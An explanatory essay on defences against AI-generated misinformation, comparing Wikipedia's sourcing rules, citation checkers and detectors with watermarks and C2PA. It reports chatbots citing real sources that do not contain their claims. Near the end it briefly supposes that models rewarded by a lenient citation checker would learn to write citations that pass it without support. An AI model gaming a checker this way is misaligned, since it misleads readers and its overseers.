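# Sourcing rules, archive links and citation norms as defences against AI-generated misinformation, compared with watermarks and C2PA

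## What provenance means, and the four questions it can answer

Provenance is the record of where a claim or a file came from and what happened to it along the way. In the art trade, a painting's provenance is its chain of owners. Online, provenance includes the footnote after a sentence in an encyclopedia and the date that a camera stores in a picture file. Readers could usually skip both and use a quicker test. If a page was well written or a photograph was detailed, they could assume that someone had taken care over it, and people who take care tend to be right more often.

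That test works only while fabrication takes a lot of trouble, and generative AI systems, which produce new material on request, have made it easy. *Synthetic content* is text, images, audio or video that such a system has produced wholly or mainly. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), the US standards agency's survey of technical methods, uses a broader definition that includes material that algorithms have significantly altered.

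### What cheap fluency changed

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026. It estimated that in August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text that a language model (the AI behind chatbots) had written or revised, up from close to zero before 2022. The share was 27.5% on the sites that the rest of the web links to least and 11.6% on the most central ones. The team corrected for its detectors' errors, so the estimate is more reliable than a raw count of flagged pages. However, it does not distinguish pages that a chatbot wrote entirely from pages that it only tidied, and it does not measure accuracy.

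The change affected Wikipedia early. Its volunteer editors have traditionally judged unknown contributors by whether their writing is coherent and shows some familiarity with the subject. Sage Ross, a longtime editor, is chief technology officer of Wiki Education, which helps students and academics contribute to Wikipedia. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) summarises a panel discussion in which Ross said that plausible AI text "really breaks down those signals". The need for a neutral, encyclopedic tone used to be a small barrier too, because anyone who wanted to promote a product had to work at sounding disinterested. A chatbot can now produce that tone for them. Removing bad text has not become correspondingly easier. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* quotes the complaint that fast production of bogus content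 is a problem unless editors can delete it just as fast.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) measured the same loss in a hiring market, Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and workers bid for them with cover letters. In April 2023 the site gave workers on its more expensive membership plans a button that wrote a letter to fit the job post. Before then, a letter that closely matched the post was a fair predictor of a reply from the employer. Afterwards that correlation fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the button, presumably because employers could not tell which were which. Employers relied more on the site's score of each worker's past jobs, which was harder to fake, and its correlation with replies rose by 22%. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before the button appeared, so some of the 52% decline may be due to AI writing in general.

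*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 2.1 million preprints, papers that researchers post before peer review, up to June 2024. It measured the complexity of their writing by sentence length and syllables per word, and used later publication in a journal or conference as a rough stand-in for quality. More complex writing went with better odds of publication among papers without signs of AI help, but with worse odds among papers that had them. Reviewers' scores at a large machine-learning conference followed the same pattern. The detection method is imperfect and the models of that period are old, but in AI-assisted papers polished writing had become, if anything, a mild sign of lower quality.

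The evidence on images is more mixed. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, asked 165 people to tell real photographs from AI images chosen to be difficult, and they were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. But in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), the human participants were right about 85% of the time on portraits from two well-known generators. Accuracy evidently depends a lot on which images are used, and someone who wants to deceive will choose convincing ones.

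Looking harder for signs of AI can also lead people to reject real media. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (Elmas, 2026) compared the crowd's verdict with the known answer for 285 posts on r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum where members judge whether an image, video or audio clip is real. The crowd was right 72% of the time. It mistook 55 real items for AI and 24 AI items for real, and over the year it grew more likely to misjudge real ones. About 70% of the comments that gave reasons pointed to a perceptible detail, such as a hand or a shadow, while only 4% traced the item to its source. The forum forbids giving away the answer in its guessing threads, which probably lowers the 4% figure. Even so, most members were still judging items by appearance, only with more suspicion.

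### Four separate questions

If readers can't tell much about a piece of content from how it looks, they have to ask four different questions about it directly.

- **Origin:** who or what made this: a person, a camera or a model?
- **Support:** does the cited source contain what the claim asserts?
- **Fixity:** is the copy now on the screen the same as the copy that somebody cited or published?
- **Truth:** is the claim true?

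Provenance covers origin, support and fixity. A good record may make truth easier to judge, but it doesn't settle it.

People often confuse these questions, partly because "provenance" has several meanings. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which publishes an open standard for records attached to media files, uses the word for the facts about the history of a piece of digital content. This definition covers origin and fixity but not whether a footnote supports the claim it is attached to. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Strengthening Information Integrity with Provenance for AI-Generated Text Using ‘Fuzzy Provenance’ Solutions* uses the word more narrowly still, for any verifiable sign of whether a human or an AI wrote a text. According to the memo, such a sign helps readers decide whether to rely on the facts in a text, because AI-generated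 news reports are currently more prone to fabrication than human ones. This may well be right as a rule of thumb, but knowing whether a human or an AI wrote a text doesn't establish whether it is true.

Wikipedia deliberately separates whether a source supports a claim from whether the claim is true. Under its verifiability policy, an editor who is certain of a fact still may not add it until a reliable source has published it, and the source must directly support the sentence. The policy's older wording, "verifiability, not truth", is better read as a division of labour than as indifference to truth. Thousands of strangers will never agree on what is true by arguing from their own knowledge, but any two of them can open the same book at the same page and check whether it supports the sentence. The drawback is that a sentence can pass this check by accurately citing a mistaken newspaper,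 and a true sentence fails if its footnote points to the wrong source.

Fixity is independent of both. A web page may have contained the claim when an editor cited it, and a later redesign may have removed the claim. Even a perfectly preserved copy of a page doesn't support the claim if the page never contained it.

People most often confuse origin with truth. C2PA writes in its explainer that people cannot tell from provenance information alone whether content is true, accurate or factual. A press release can provably come from a government and still be false. Participants in a workshop that the Royal Society and the BBC held in September 2022 pointed out that someone could photograph a fake picture. The camera would correctly record that it took the photograph, even though the picture it photographed was fake.

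The Royal Society's summary of that workshop, *Generative AI, content provenance and a public service internet*, warned that the public would read labels about origin as marks of truth. If that happens, a truthful but unlabelled photograph from an old phone starts to look fake. Anyone embarrassed by genuine footage can then dismiss it as fake, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend.

Similarly, knowing a text's origin does not establish its quality. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026), a study of 69,209 health informatics articles, argues that editors should judge manuscripts by their scholarship and by whether someone takes responsibility for them, whatever tools the writer used. In that sample, AI assistance was not simply a marker of weaker work. This need not conflict with the preprint findings. Kusumegi and colleagues found that elaborate prose was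 no longer a good sign in AI-assisted papers, which does not mean that those papers were bad.

Origin is still useful as a clue to the other answers, sometimes a strong one, and it can help a community with little time decide which items to check first. But it is a mistake to treat origin as settling the other questions.

### Two families of defence

The defences against synthetic misinformation fall into two families, which differ in who does the work.

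*Community norms* are rules that the members of a site or profession make and enforce themselves. For example, a contributor may have to name a source that others can check, keep a dated copy of it, or disclose the use of AI, and a fact-checker may have to show the evidence behind a verdict. People enforce these rules by reading the work in question. NIST puts normative approaches in a separate category with education, regulation and market incentives, and largely leaves them out of its survey. It also observes that technical methods affect society only through the people and organisations that use them.

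*Technical marks* are records that software attaches to content. A *watermark* is a signal that the generator hides in the content itself, in the pixels of an image or the word choices of a text, and that a matching detector can read. *Metadata* is information about a file, such as its time of creation, that travels alongside the content. *Signed metadata* adds a cryptographic signature, which shows who signed the record and exposes later tampering. The C2PA standard, known to the public as Content Credentials, uses signed metadata.

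An *AI-text detector* belongs to neither family. It is a classifier that estimates from the wording alone, with no attached record to read, whether a machine wrote a text. Its output is therefore a guess, and a sensible community treats it as one. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) describes using a detector only to pick out text that a person should then compare with its sources.

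A missing citation also means something different from a missing technical mark. Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, the burden of proof lies with whoever adds the material, so a missing citation counts against the claim, and any editor may remove a sentence that needs one and lacks it. A missing technical mark proves very little, because most honest photographs have none, and a dishonest user can choose a generator that adds none or strip the record afterwards. C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials. Sourcing norms can put the burden on the contributor because people are ready to enforce them, and those people's time is the main resource the norms require. Technical marks involve less work for the reader, but they depend on the cooperation of whoever built the tool and whoever passes the file along.

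### Four test items

Four items, A to D, are enough to pull the questions apart and to compare the defences on equal terms.

| Item | Origin | Support | Fixity | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A.** A chatbot-written sentence that cites a real source which does not contain the claim | A model | Fails | Passes | Unknown |
| **B.** A genuine photograph with a false caption | Passes: a camera | Fails | Passes | Fails |
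| **C.** An AI-generated picture of an event that never happened, posted anonymously | Fails | Fails: no source | Can pass | Fails |
| **D.** An accurate AI-drafted sentence that a person has checked against its source | A model, then a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Item A fails on support because its source does not contain the information cited to it. The source exists and nobody has altered it, so a reader who only checks that the link works will not notice the problem. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026) reports cases of this sort and points out that they leave readers unable to tell whether the sentence is true. It may be, but the next person has to research it from scratch.

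Item B fails on support and truth if we treat the photograph as the source and the caption as the claim that rests on it. The photograph came from a camera and has not been altered, so a perfect record of its origin and fixity would make the false caption seem somewhat more credible. NIST warns of this problem when it says that legitimate content taken out of context can create a false sense of trust. The problem can arise without generative AI.

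Item C fails on origin because it looks like a photograph but no camera took it. It fails on support because the poster offers nothing besides the picture, and it also fails on truth. It can still pass on fixity, since a thousand reposts may match the first upload exactly. In October 2026, a picture circulated of a man in midair, supposedly thrown from a roller coaster at Six Flags Over Georgia that month. Lead Stories' *FAKE Image Shows Man In Midair After Being Thrown From Goliath* (2026) traced it to an AI-generated reel from the previous year that showed invented theme-park collapses.

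Some fakes of this type start out honestly labelled. A viral clip of a truck pushing a car off a railway crossing carried an AI-content notice when it first appeared, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Of Truck Pushing Car From Railway Crossing* (2026), but people later shared it as a real event. Whoever labelled the clip had answered the origin question correctly, but the answer did not reach the later audience.

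Item D fails none of the four, so it shows which defences reject text for the wrong reason. A detector may flag it, a watermark may correctly identify it as machine-made, and a ban on chatbot text will exclude it whatever its merits. Wiki Education asks contributors of flagged text to confirm each claim by quoting the passage they relied on, and treats the text as allowable if they can. Items A and D both began with a model, so a test that checks only whether a model wrote the text can't distinguish them. Someone has to open the source to do that.

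## Requiring a source for every claim

Wikipedia's editors wrote their verifiability policy long before chatbots existed, but it already rules out a chatbot's sentence that cites a real source which doesn't contain the claim. How well the policy works against AI text depends mostly on who has to check the citations and how long that takes.

### How the policy works

Everything in a Wikipedia article must be verifiable, but not everything needs a footnote. Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires an *inline citation*, a footnote attached to a particular statement, for quotations, for anything that somebody has challenged or is likely to challenge, and for contentious statements about people who are alive or recently died. An editor can write that Paris is the capital of France without a citation because nobody is likely to object, but if somebody does, the sentence needs a source. Wikipedia's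 essay on verifiability challenges describes a challenge as any good-faith claim that no reliable source contains the material. After a challenge, nobody may restore the sentence without a citation.

The source must also *directly support* the statement. Wikipedia's explanatory page *Directly supports* defines this as the information being explicitly present in the source. A source on the same topic isn't enough, and an editor may not combine two sources to reach a conclusion that neither contains. Surprising or important claims need several good sources.

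The burden of proof starts with the contributor, but a note to the policy shifts part of it to anyone who wants to remove the material. Once the contributor has supplied a source that they believe in good faith to be sufficient, the person objecting must name a specific problem, for example that the source is unreliable or doesn't support the claim. This sensibly protects against people who delete whatever they dislike. However, a newcomer with a chatbot can now supply forty plausible footnotes, quite possibly in good faith, without having read any of the sources. The next editor must then open the source for each footnote before objecting to it.

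If a statement needs a footnote and has none, an editor can look for a source, add a "citation needed" tag or remove the statement. They should remove unsourced contentious claims about living people immediately. If there is a footnote but the editor can't get the source, they can add a "verification needed" tag to ask someone else to check. They may not reject a source merely because it is expensive or exists only on paper, and a volunteer exchange helps people find copies. When two editors disagree about whether a source supports a sentence, whoever has the source should quote the relevant passage. If the source doesn't contain the information, the editor tags the sentence "failed verification" or removes it.

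Failed verification usually has consequences only for the text, but repeated failures can also affect the contributor. 404 Media's *AI translations are adding hallucinations to Wikipedia articles* reports that editors found errors in the work of OKA, a non-profit whose translators use chatbots. The editors decided to block any OKA translator who received four correct warnings about failed verification within six months, but they did not ban the project.

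### Missing, invented and unsupportive citations

Missing citations are the easiest failure to notice, and software can count them. *Citation Detective*, a public tool released with *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia* (2023), finds the sentences on a page that need a citation and calculates what share of them lack one. Across Wikipedia, that share fell between 2010 and 2020. Articles on biology and the earth did better than biographies and articles on the military, and popular articles did better than randomly chosen ones.

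Wikipedia's editing software can also ask for a source before an edit goes live. From 8 November to 8 December 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, tested this prompt, called Reference Check, by showing it for some edits and not others. According to results on Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's public task tracker, contributors who saw the prompt were much more likely to add a reference, and other editors undid their additions 13.7% less often in relative terms. The completion rate was slightly lower with the prompt, at 87.1% compared with 90.6% without it. These results are encouraging for edits by people who neglect to cite sources, but less so for chatbot text, which tends to include footnotes already.

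Editors can find invented citations, which name sources that don't exist, by looking up the title or link. Wikipedia's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide*, advice from volunteers who find and repair AI text, tells editors to remove both the citation and the content that relied on it. If a whole article is obviously a chatbot's work, they can reduce it to a stub (a very short article), move it back to draft if it is recent, or propose its deletion, in some cases under the speedy-deletion rule G15.

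Software is fairly good at this lookup. *CiteCheck* (2026) presents a system that searches scholarly databases for the cited work, has a language model compare the citation with the closest match, and labels the citation as exact, slightly wrong or seriously wrong. The test material was 982 physics citations, some of which the researchers had deliberately corrupted, and the system correctly labelled 88.9% of the portion held back for testing. But even a perfect score would mean only that the source exists and that the citation describes it correctly.

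Failed verification, the problem with item A, is harder to catch because a person or program has to compare the sentence with the text of the source. Counting missing citations or looking up the source in a database won't detect it.

Language models are prone to this failure because citing a source and using it are different operations. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises an experiment in which van Dort and Heuss looked inside a model that retrieves documents before it answers. They found that whether the model attached a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage. The same review describes a 2025 test of seven models by Wu and colleagues, in which 50% to 90% of responses lacked full support from the sources they cited. Even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's individual statements had no support.

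GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer systems search far more, but that doesn't necessarily make their citations more accurate. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier test by Onweller and colleagues of 14 models working as research agents, which search repeatedly and then write a long answer with citations. When the number of searches and other tool uses rose from 2 to 150, the agents' citation accuracy fell by about 42%. Presumably, having more pages makes it harder to keep track of which fact came from which page. Wiki Education reports that in September 2026 Sage Ross still considered this the weak point of current models. Ross said that they can get facts right and suggest useful sources, but that AI "usually completely breaks down" when it has to match a particular claim to the source that contains it.

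### What Wiki Education found in 178 flagged articles

The best evidence of what this does to Wikipedia comes from Wiki Education's clean-up of its own programmes. The organisation brings in about 19% of new active editors on English Wikipedia, most of them university students who write for Wikipedia as coursework. Its staff had been spot-checking for invented citations since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In the first half of 2025 they noticed more and more text that looked chatbot-written, with bold words and bulleted lists in odd places. Other editors can fix the style, so the staff mainly wanted to know whether the text was accurate.

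Ross collected all 3,078 new articles the programmes had produced since 2022 and ran them through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. Pangram flagged 178 of them, or about 6%. None of the flagged articles dated from before the launch of ChatGPT, and the share flagged rose each term afterwards. About half of Wiki Education's staff then spent a month that summer reviewing the text of the 178 articles.

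They expected to find sources that didn't exist, but only 7% of the articles, about a dozen, contained any. The rest cited real and relevant sources, but more than two thirds of the articles failed verification, and in most of the flagged articles nearly every cited sentence failed. Much of this text had looked acceptable at first glance. An editor who knew that chatbots invent references and checked only that each one was real would have passed most of it.

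Cleaning up the articles probably took far longer than writing them. Staff moved recent articles back to the contributors' private drafting pages, reduced others to stubs and proposed some for deletion. Other Wikipedia editors then cancelled several of the proposed deletions, even though chatbots had made up the content. Wiki Education thinks this shows how much Wikipedians' opinions about AI vary. Editors may also find it hard to believe that an article with a full set of real footnotes isn't supported by its sources.

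The study has some important limits. It counts failed articles, but the published account doesn't specify how many sentences had to fail before the staff failed an article. The contributors were newcomers, using whatever chatbots they had between late 2022 and mid-2025. More importantly, the staff reviewed articles that a detector, Pangram, had flagged. These may be cruder than AI text in general, since a contributor who rewrote a chatbot's draft and checked each source might well escape the detector. The staff also didn't review human-written articles in the same way. The collection included 2,900 unflagged articles by similar contributors, and reviewing even fifty of them would have provided a comparison.

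### How often do ordinary citations fail?

Without that control group, the comparison has to come from elsewhere, and the available figures vary enormously.

Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, examined 1,485 Wikipedia articles about people. They split each sentence into the smallest claims it makes and had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, compare each claim with the cited source. Of the claims in the main body of the articles, 26.5% had no support in the sources that the researchers could obtain. The method accounts for some of this figure. Many of the articles rely on books and paywalled sources, which the researchers couldn't check, and an editor may put the footnote that supports a sentence elsewhere in the paragraph. When three of the researchers labelled 160 claims by hand, they agreed with one another only moderately, so what counts as support is partly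 a matter of judgment.

The Wikipedia editor Alaexis gives a much lower figure in *AI Source Verification*. Alaexis maintains a tool that checks citations with a language model, and found genuine problems in roughly 2% to 5% of references. The tool misses some bad citations, so the true rate is probably a little higher.

Newcomers do worse. For Wikimedia Phabricator's *Exploration of automated verifiability checks*, a Wikimedia Foundation researcher hand-checked 51 citations added in December 2025 by people with fewer than ten edits. About 30% of the sources fully supported the claim, 25% supported part of it and 25% didn't support it. The rest were in other languages or wouldn't open. Some of these newcomers may have used chatbots, so this isn't a purely human baseline either. But the newcomers resemble Wiki Education's participants more closely than the average Wikipedia editor does.

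Much of the variation comes from what people count. One of the newcomers' sentences stated that Soundgarden was among the first grunge bands to sign to a major label when it signed to A&M Records in 1989. The researcher counted four claims in it, and the first fifty sentences averaged 4.5. If, for illustration, each claim had an independent 26.5% chance of lacking support, only about a quarter of the sentences would be fully supported, even though nearly three quarters of the claims were. Failures tend to cluster, so the real share of fully supported sentences would be higher. Even so, a strict reader and a lenient one can report very different failure rates for the same article.

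None of these studies used Wiki Education's method, so error rates in flagged text and human text can't be compared exactly, but the difference is hard to explain away. Human contributors often get a detail wrong or cite a source for slightly more than it contains. An article in which nearly every cited sentence fails verification has a more serious problem. If those failures are complete, even the highest failure rate these studies found for human text is far lower.

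### What changed when Wiki Education intervened

After the review, Wiki Education began running its participants' edits through Pangram in near real time. It also created a training module whose main message was never to paste chatbot text into Wikipedia, a position that the English Wikipedia community adopted as a guideline in March 2026. When Pangram flagged an edit, the contributor received an automatic email. Staff, instructors or other Wikipedians undid any flagged addition to a live article, and some participants undid their own after the email. The text could be restored if the instructor vouched for its accuracy and could find the specific facts in the cited sources, but many instructors tried to do this and found that they couldn't.

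In the second half of 2025 the system produced 1,406 alerts. Of these, 314 (22%) concerned live articles, and most of the others came from early exercises and drafts. Of the 6,357 new editors Wiki Education supported that autumn, 217 had more than one alert. About 5% of participants added flagged text to live articles, whereas the organisation had expected about 25% from the trend of earlier terms.

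The 25% is an extrapolation. No group of students went without the training and the emails, and the trend might have flattened anyway as students learned what chatbots are bad at or as instructors changed their assignments. The 5% includes only text that Pangram caught. Students who know that a detector will check their work have a reason to disguise AI text, and software exists for that purpose. Wiki Education acknowledges that it has no good way to measure how much AI text the detector misses.

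In a follow-up study, Ross and three university researchers, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Francesco Salvi of Princeton and Robert Cummings of Mississippi, have been tracking the share of student-contributed content that Pangram flags each term. According to results Wiki Education published in July 2026, the share was near zero until ChatGPT was released, peaked in spring 2025, and dropped to just above 10% after the interventions began that autumn. This doesn't conflict with the 5% figure, which is the share of people who added flagged text to live articles, not the share of content. The timing of the drop is decent evidence that the interventions caused it, though this was not a controlled test. The results so far cover how often the detector flags text, and the team had not yet worked out how AI affects the quality of the articles.

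If the drop is real, it is probably because the programme reached students early. Most alerts arrived while a student was still on a practice exercise. The student then had an explanation, an instructor and a grade to think about, unlike an anonymous user who pastes a chatbot's article into Wikipedia.

### What checking costs

Checking citations wears volunteers out because it takes much longer than generating an article with a chatbot. If an article has 40 cited sentences and an editor needs 5 minutes to open each source, find the right passage and compare it with the sentence, checking the article takes 200 minutes. A chatbot can write it in one. These figures are illustrative, and a short web page may take one minute to check, while a book ordered from a library may take a week. But the estimated ratio would have to be 200 times too high for checking to be as quick as writing.

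Checking citations across a whole site also takes a lot of time. Visual editor users made 78,460 edits that added a citation to English Wikipedia in December 2025, according to Wikimedia Phabricator. Checking one citation per edit, at an illustrative 5 minutes each, would take about 6,500 hours, or a month's full-time work for about 40 people. Wiki Education's *Reflecting on the Fall 2025 term for the Wikipedia Student Program* (2026) reports that 6,410 enrolled students added 49,500 references in a single term. Checking these at the same rate would take over 4,000 hours. Editors have never checked everything. They checked what looked doubtful, but AI text has made appearance a much less reliable guide to what needs checking.

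An editor needs the full 200 minutes to keep an article, but rejecting one can take much less time. If 36 of the 40 sentences fail, which is about what "nearly every cited sentence" implies, an editor who spends ten minutes checking two at random will find at least one failure more than 99% of the time. If a better chatbot gets 38 of the 40 right, an editor who spends 25 minutes checking five at random has only a 24% chance of finding a bad one. So as chatbots improve, their articles will contain fewer errors, but spot checks will catch a smaller share of the articles that still have some.

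Communities can also move the work of checking back to the contributor. Wiki Education, for example, asks people whose text Pangram has flagged to quote the source passage behind each claim. The contributor then spends the 200 minutes, and the reviewer only has to compare two short texts. Many contributors will give up instead, which also saves the reviewer time. Communities could ask for the same evidence before anyone suspects a problem. Wikimedia's *Citation Location Needed*, a talk at the 2026 Wikimania conference, argued that citations should point to a page number or quote the relevant passage, because spurious citations are easier to construct than to detect. Wikipedia's citation templates already have fields for this, but the practice is optional and few editors follow it. A chatbot could invent a quotation too, but that is much easier to expose than a vague paraphrase, because a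 reader with the text on screen can search for the exact words.

Wiki Education is also getting more people to check claims against their sources. In a new exercise, students take text that Pangram flagged in an earlier student's contribution, read the source and try to verify the claim. Peer reviewers now have to do the same with each other's work. Students who have searched a source for facts it doesn't contain will probably be more careful with chatbots afterwards.

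### Software that compares claims with sources

If reading is the bottleneck, a machine could do some of it. Meta's SIDE, described in *Improving Wikipedia Verifiability with AI* (2022), was an early attempt. It scored how well each cited page supported a claim and ranked citations from best to worst. The test mixed citations from Wikipedia's best articles with citations that editors had tagged as failing verification. At a cut-off where SIDE caught only 15% of the failures, about 90% of the citations it flagged were genuine failures. It was therefore useful for finding the worst cases but not for confirming that the rest were sound. SIDE also searched the web for better sources. The University of Edinburgh's *Wikipedia at 24* notes that human editors preferred SIDE's suggested replacements for the 10% of citations it rated least verifiable.

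General-purpose chatbots can now compare a claim with its cited source without special training. When an editor clicks a footnote in the tool that Alaexis maintains, the software fetches the source and a language model classifies the claim as fully supported, partly supported or unsupported. Alaexis reports that the tool catches about 70% of unsupported citations and wrongly flags fewer than 15% of good ones.

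At those rates, most of the tool's warnings would be false alarms when few references are bad. If 50 of 1,000 ordinary references are bad, the tool catches 35 of them but, at a 15% error rate, also flags about 140 good ones, so four in five warnings are false. If only 20 are bad, more than nine in ten warnings are false. The tool does much better on suspicious text. In a chatbot-written article with 40 citations, 36 of them bad, it would flag about 25 of the bad ones and perhaps one good one. This calculation assumes that the error rates stay the same, which nobody has shown. But it suggests using an AI-text detector to select articles, then a citation checker to select sentences within them, before a person opens the sources.

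The accuracy figures also come from a small benchmark of about 100 checks, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Identify cases where reference does not support published claim*. In the same discussion, Alaexis says existing tools struggle when several footnotes each support a different part of a sentence. The tool had 14 active users in early 2026.

The Wikimedia Foundation has been exploring whether something similar could run across the whole site. The software couldn't reach a verdict on almost half of the citations. About 10% couldn't be evaluated, mostly because they had no web address, as with a printed book. Roughly 25% of the sites blocked the software, and another 10% or so only appeared to load, for instance because the text was behind a paywall. The remaining citations would still amount to about 40,000 edits a month, nearly one a minute. On 37 hand-labelled examples, a fairly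 small open model matched the human judgments reasonably well but tended to be too strict. In one case it flagged a citation because the source didn't mention that the singer Sabrina Carpenter is American.

Software checks free online sources most easily, so a site that relied heavily on automatic checking might push contributors towards those sources and give them no credit for library research. One instructor on Wiki Education's panel observed that chatbots already favour free online sources over authoritative books and paywalled scholarship.

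Leung and colleagues tested eight models from 2025 and early 2026 on a deliberately difficult set of 624 claims with citations, covering 25 topics. The researchers had altered about 60% of the claims. One altered claim described a Taylor series, a way to approximate functions in calculus, as a finite sum of terms. The cited textbook covered the topic but defined the series as an infinite sum. The models' F1 scores for judging whether a source supported a claim ranged from 0.65 to 0.75. F1 combines the share of good citations that a model accepted with the share of its accepted citations that were good, and a perfect score is 1. The differences between the models were within the margin of error, so expensive models had no clear advantage. The six models that helped to label the data disagreed on the 115 hardest of these judgements, and none of the six matched the human verdict in more than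 67% of those cases.

Only 18% of the citations in that test were good, so its scores don't transfer directly to Wikipedia. They do suggest that editors should check a model's verdict before removing a sentence, especially one written by a newcomer, because a false accusation might drive that person away. AI developers also increasingly use such checkers in training, rewarding a model when the checker accepts its citations. This could reduce the number of unsupported citations that models produce. But if the checker is lenient, models will learn to write citations that satisfy it even when the source doesn't support the claim, and a community that relies on similar software will miss the same mistakes.

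Software can help editors check claims while leaving the decision to them. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) built CLAIRE, which searches Wikipedia for claims that may contradict one another and shows an editor the evidence. Experienced editors who used it found 64.7% more inconsistencies in the same time. CLAIRE can uncover errors that a footnote check would miss, such as a date that an editor copied accurately from a newspaper that got it wrong. A sentence that accurately summarises an AI-generated news site would also pass a footnote check.

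## Judging the source itself

A cited page may itself be unchecked chatbot output. By mid-2025, French readers could read that cars more than ten years old would soon need a yearly technical inspection. According to Waugh (2025), in *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms*, the false story came from AI-generated news sites, and human journalists elsewhere then repeated it.

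Editors therefore have to judge the source as well, and AI authorship is only a clue to its quality. FlowingData's *Estimating how much text on the internet is generated* (2026) describes a study that classified about 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. The study found no statistically significant evidence that the growth of AI text had made the web less accurate, though this doesn't prove that it hadn't. Asking whether anyone checks what a site publishes and corrects its errors is more useful than asking whether AI wrote it.

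### How Wikipedia rates sources

Wikipedia's guideline on reliable sources calls for independent, published sources with a reputation for fact-checking and accuracy. Editors who disagree about a source can take it to the Reliable Sources Noticeboard, a public forum whose old discussions stay online. The same outlets kept coming up there, so in 2018 editors started a list of "perennial sources" that summarises what past discussions concluded. Editors generally add a source only after two or more significant discussions or one uninterrupted *request for comment*, a formal debate open to all editors.

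The ratings run from generally reliable to blacklisted, and Wikipedia's *Deprecated sources* defines what the harsher ones allow.

| Rating | What editors may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | Cite it within its field | The Verge, on technology |
| Marginally reliable | Decide case by case | Salon |
| Generally unreliable | Normally avoid it, and never cite it about a living person | CNET since November 2022 |
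| Deprecated | Cite it only for uncontroversial facts about itself | RT, the Russian state broadcaster |
| Blacklisted | Link to it only if the link is on a list of exceptions | Veterans Today |

Deprecating a source requires a request for comment, but editors can still save links to it, and somebody else has to notice and remove them. The software enforces a separate blacklist. Anyone who tries to add a blacklisted link gets an error message and can't save the edit, according to Wikipedia's deprecated sources page. The blacklist exists mainly to stop spam, so a site can be thoroughly untrustworthy without being on it. Veterans Today is both deprecated and blacklisted, because editors agreed unanimously that it publishes fake news and antisemitic conspiracy theories, and because people persistently added links to it.

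These ratings seem to change what stays in articles. *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia*, the study behind the tool that counts missing citations, found that the median lifespan of a citation fell by more than two thirds after editors deprecated or blacklisted its source. The study covers the period before AI-written news sites became common.

CNET, a long-established technology site, was an early test of how to rate a publisher that adopts AI. Wikipedia editors downgraded it in February 2023, after learning that it had been publishing AI-written articles with many factual errors. They still rated CNET generally reliable until October 2020, when the marketing company Red Ventures bought it, but reached no consensus on the next two years and rated it generally unreliable from November 2022. Citing a CNET review from 2015 is therefore still acceptable.

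### How one source comes to look like several

*Circular sourcing* occurs when a claim seems confirmed because its sources copied it from one another or from the page that cites them. Someone who found the car-inspection story on three news sites might reasonably have believed it, but all three reports could have come from the same made-up story, and finding more sources wouldn't have helped unless at least one was independent.

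The Pravda network shows how this can happen on a large scale. It is a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed it in 2024 and attributed it to Tigerweb, an IT company in Crimea. ISD's *Link by link* (2025), a study by a research group that tracks extremism and disinformation, counted 87 sites and more than 5.8 million articles since 2014. A claim can travel through the network as follows:

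1. A Russian state outlet such as RT, or a pro-Russian channel on the messaging service Telegram, publishes a claim. The EU has sanctioned RT and English Wikipedia has deprecated it, so a direct citation would attract attention.
2. A Pravda site republishes the claim, often in machine translation. The web address no longer reveals where it came from.
3. A Wikipedia contributor cites the Pravda page. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), an investigation with the Finnish group CheckFirst, found 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages.
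4. A chatbot repeats the claim, either because its developer trained it on Wikipedia or because it retrieved a Pravda page. DFRLab tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini, and none of them warned users about the network.
5. A reader finds the claim on Wikipedia, in a chatbot's answer and on what looks like a news site. The reader counts three sources, but there is only one.

DFRLab documented parts of this chain separately but didn't follow any one claim through the whole chain, so the last step is an inference. The chatbot step may also be weaker than it looks. ISD notes that some studies found leading chatbots repeating the network's narratives up to 33% of the time, but its own research found that popular chatbots rarely cited Pravda links.

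The Wikipedia figures need care too. About 79% of the links were on the Russian and Ukrainian editions, and only 133 were on the English one. DFRLab interprets the pattern as partly strategic, but the Ukrainian articles that cited the network included detailed accounts of Russian military losses, which a Kremlin sympathiser would have little reason to compile. Many contributors had probably just found a convenient news aggregator. Counting the links also doesn't measure how many of the sentences citing them were false.

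Professional publishers made the same mistake. ISD found 919 sites that had linked to Pravda articles between July 2024 and July 2025, and examined one page from each of the 303 that published in English. Of these pages, 81% treated the Pravda article as credible, including pages from The Atlantic, Politico and Forbes. Only 3% explained that the article came from a Russia-aligned operation. One page is too little to judge an outlet by, but these pages show that a generally reliable publication can pass on a claim from a source that Wikipedia's editors would reject.

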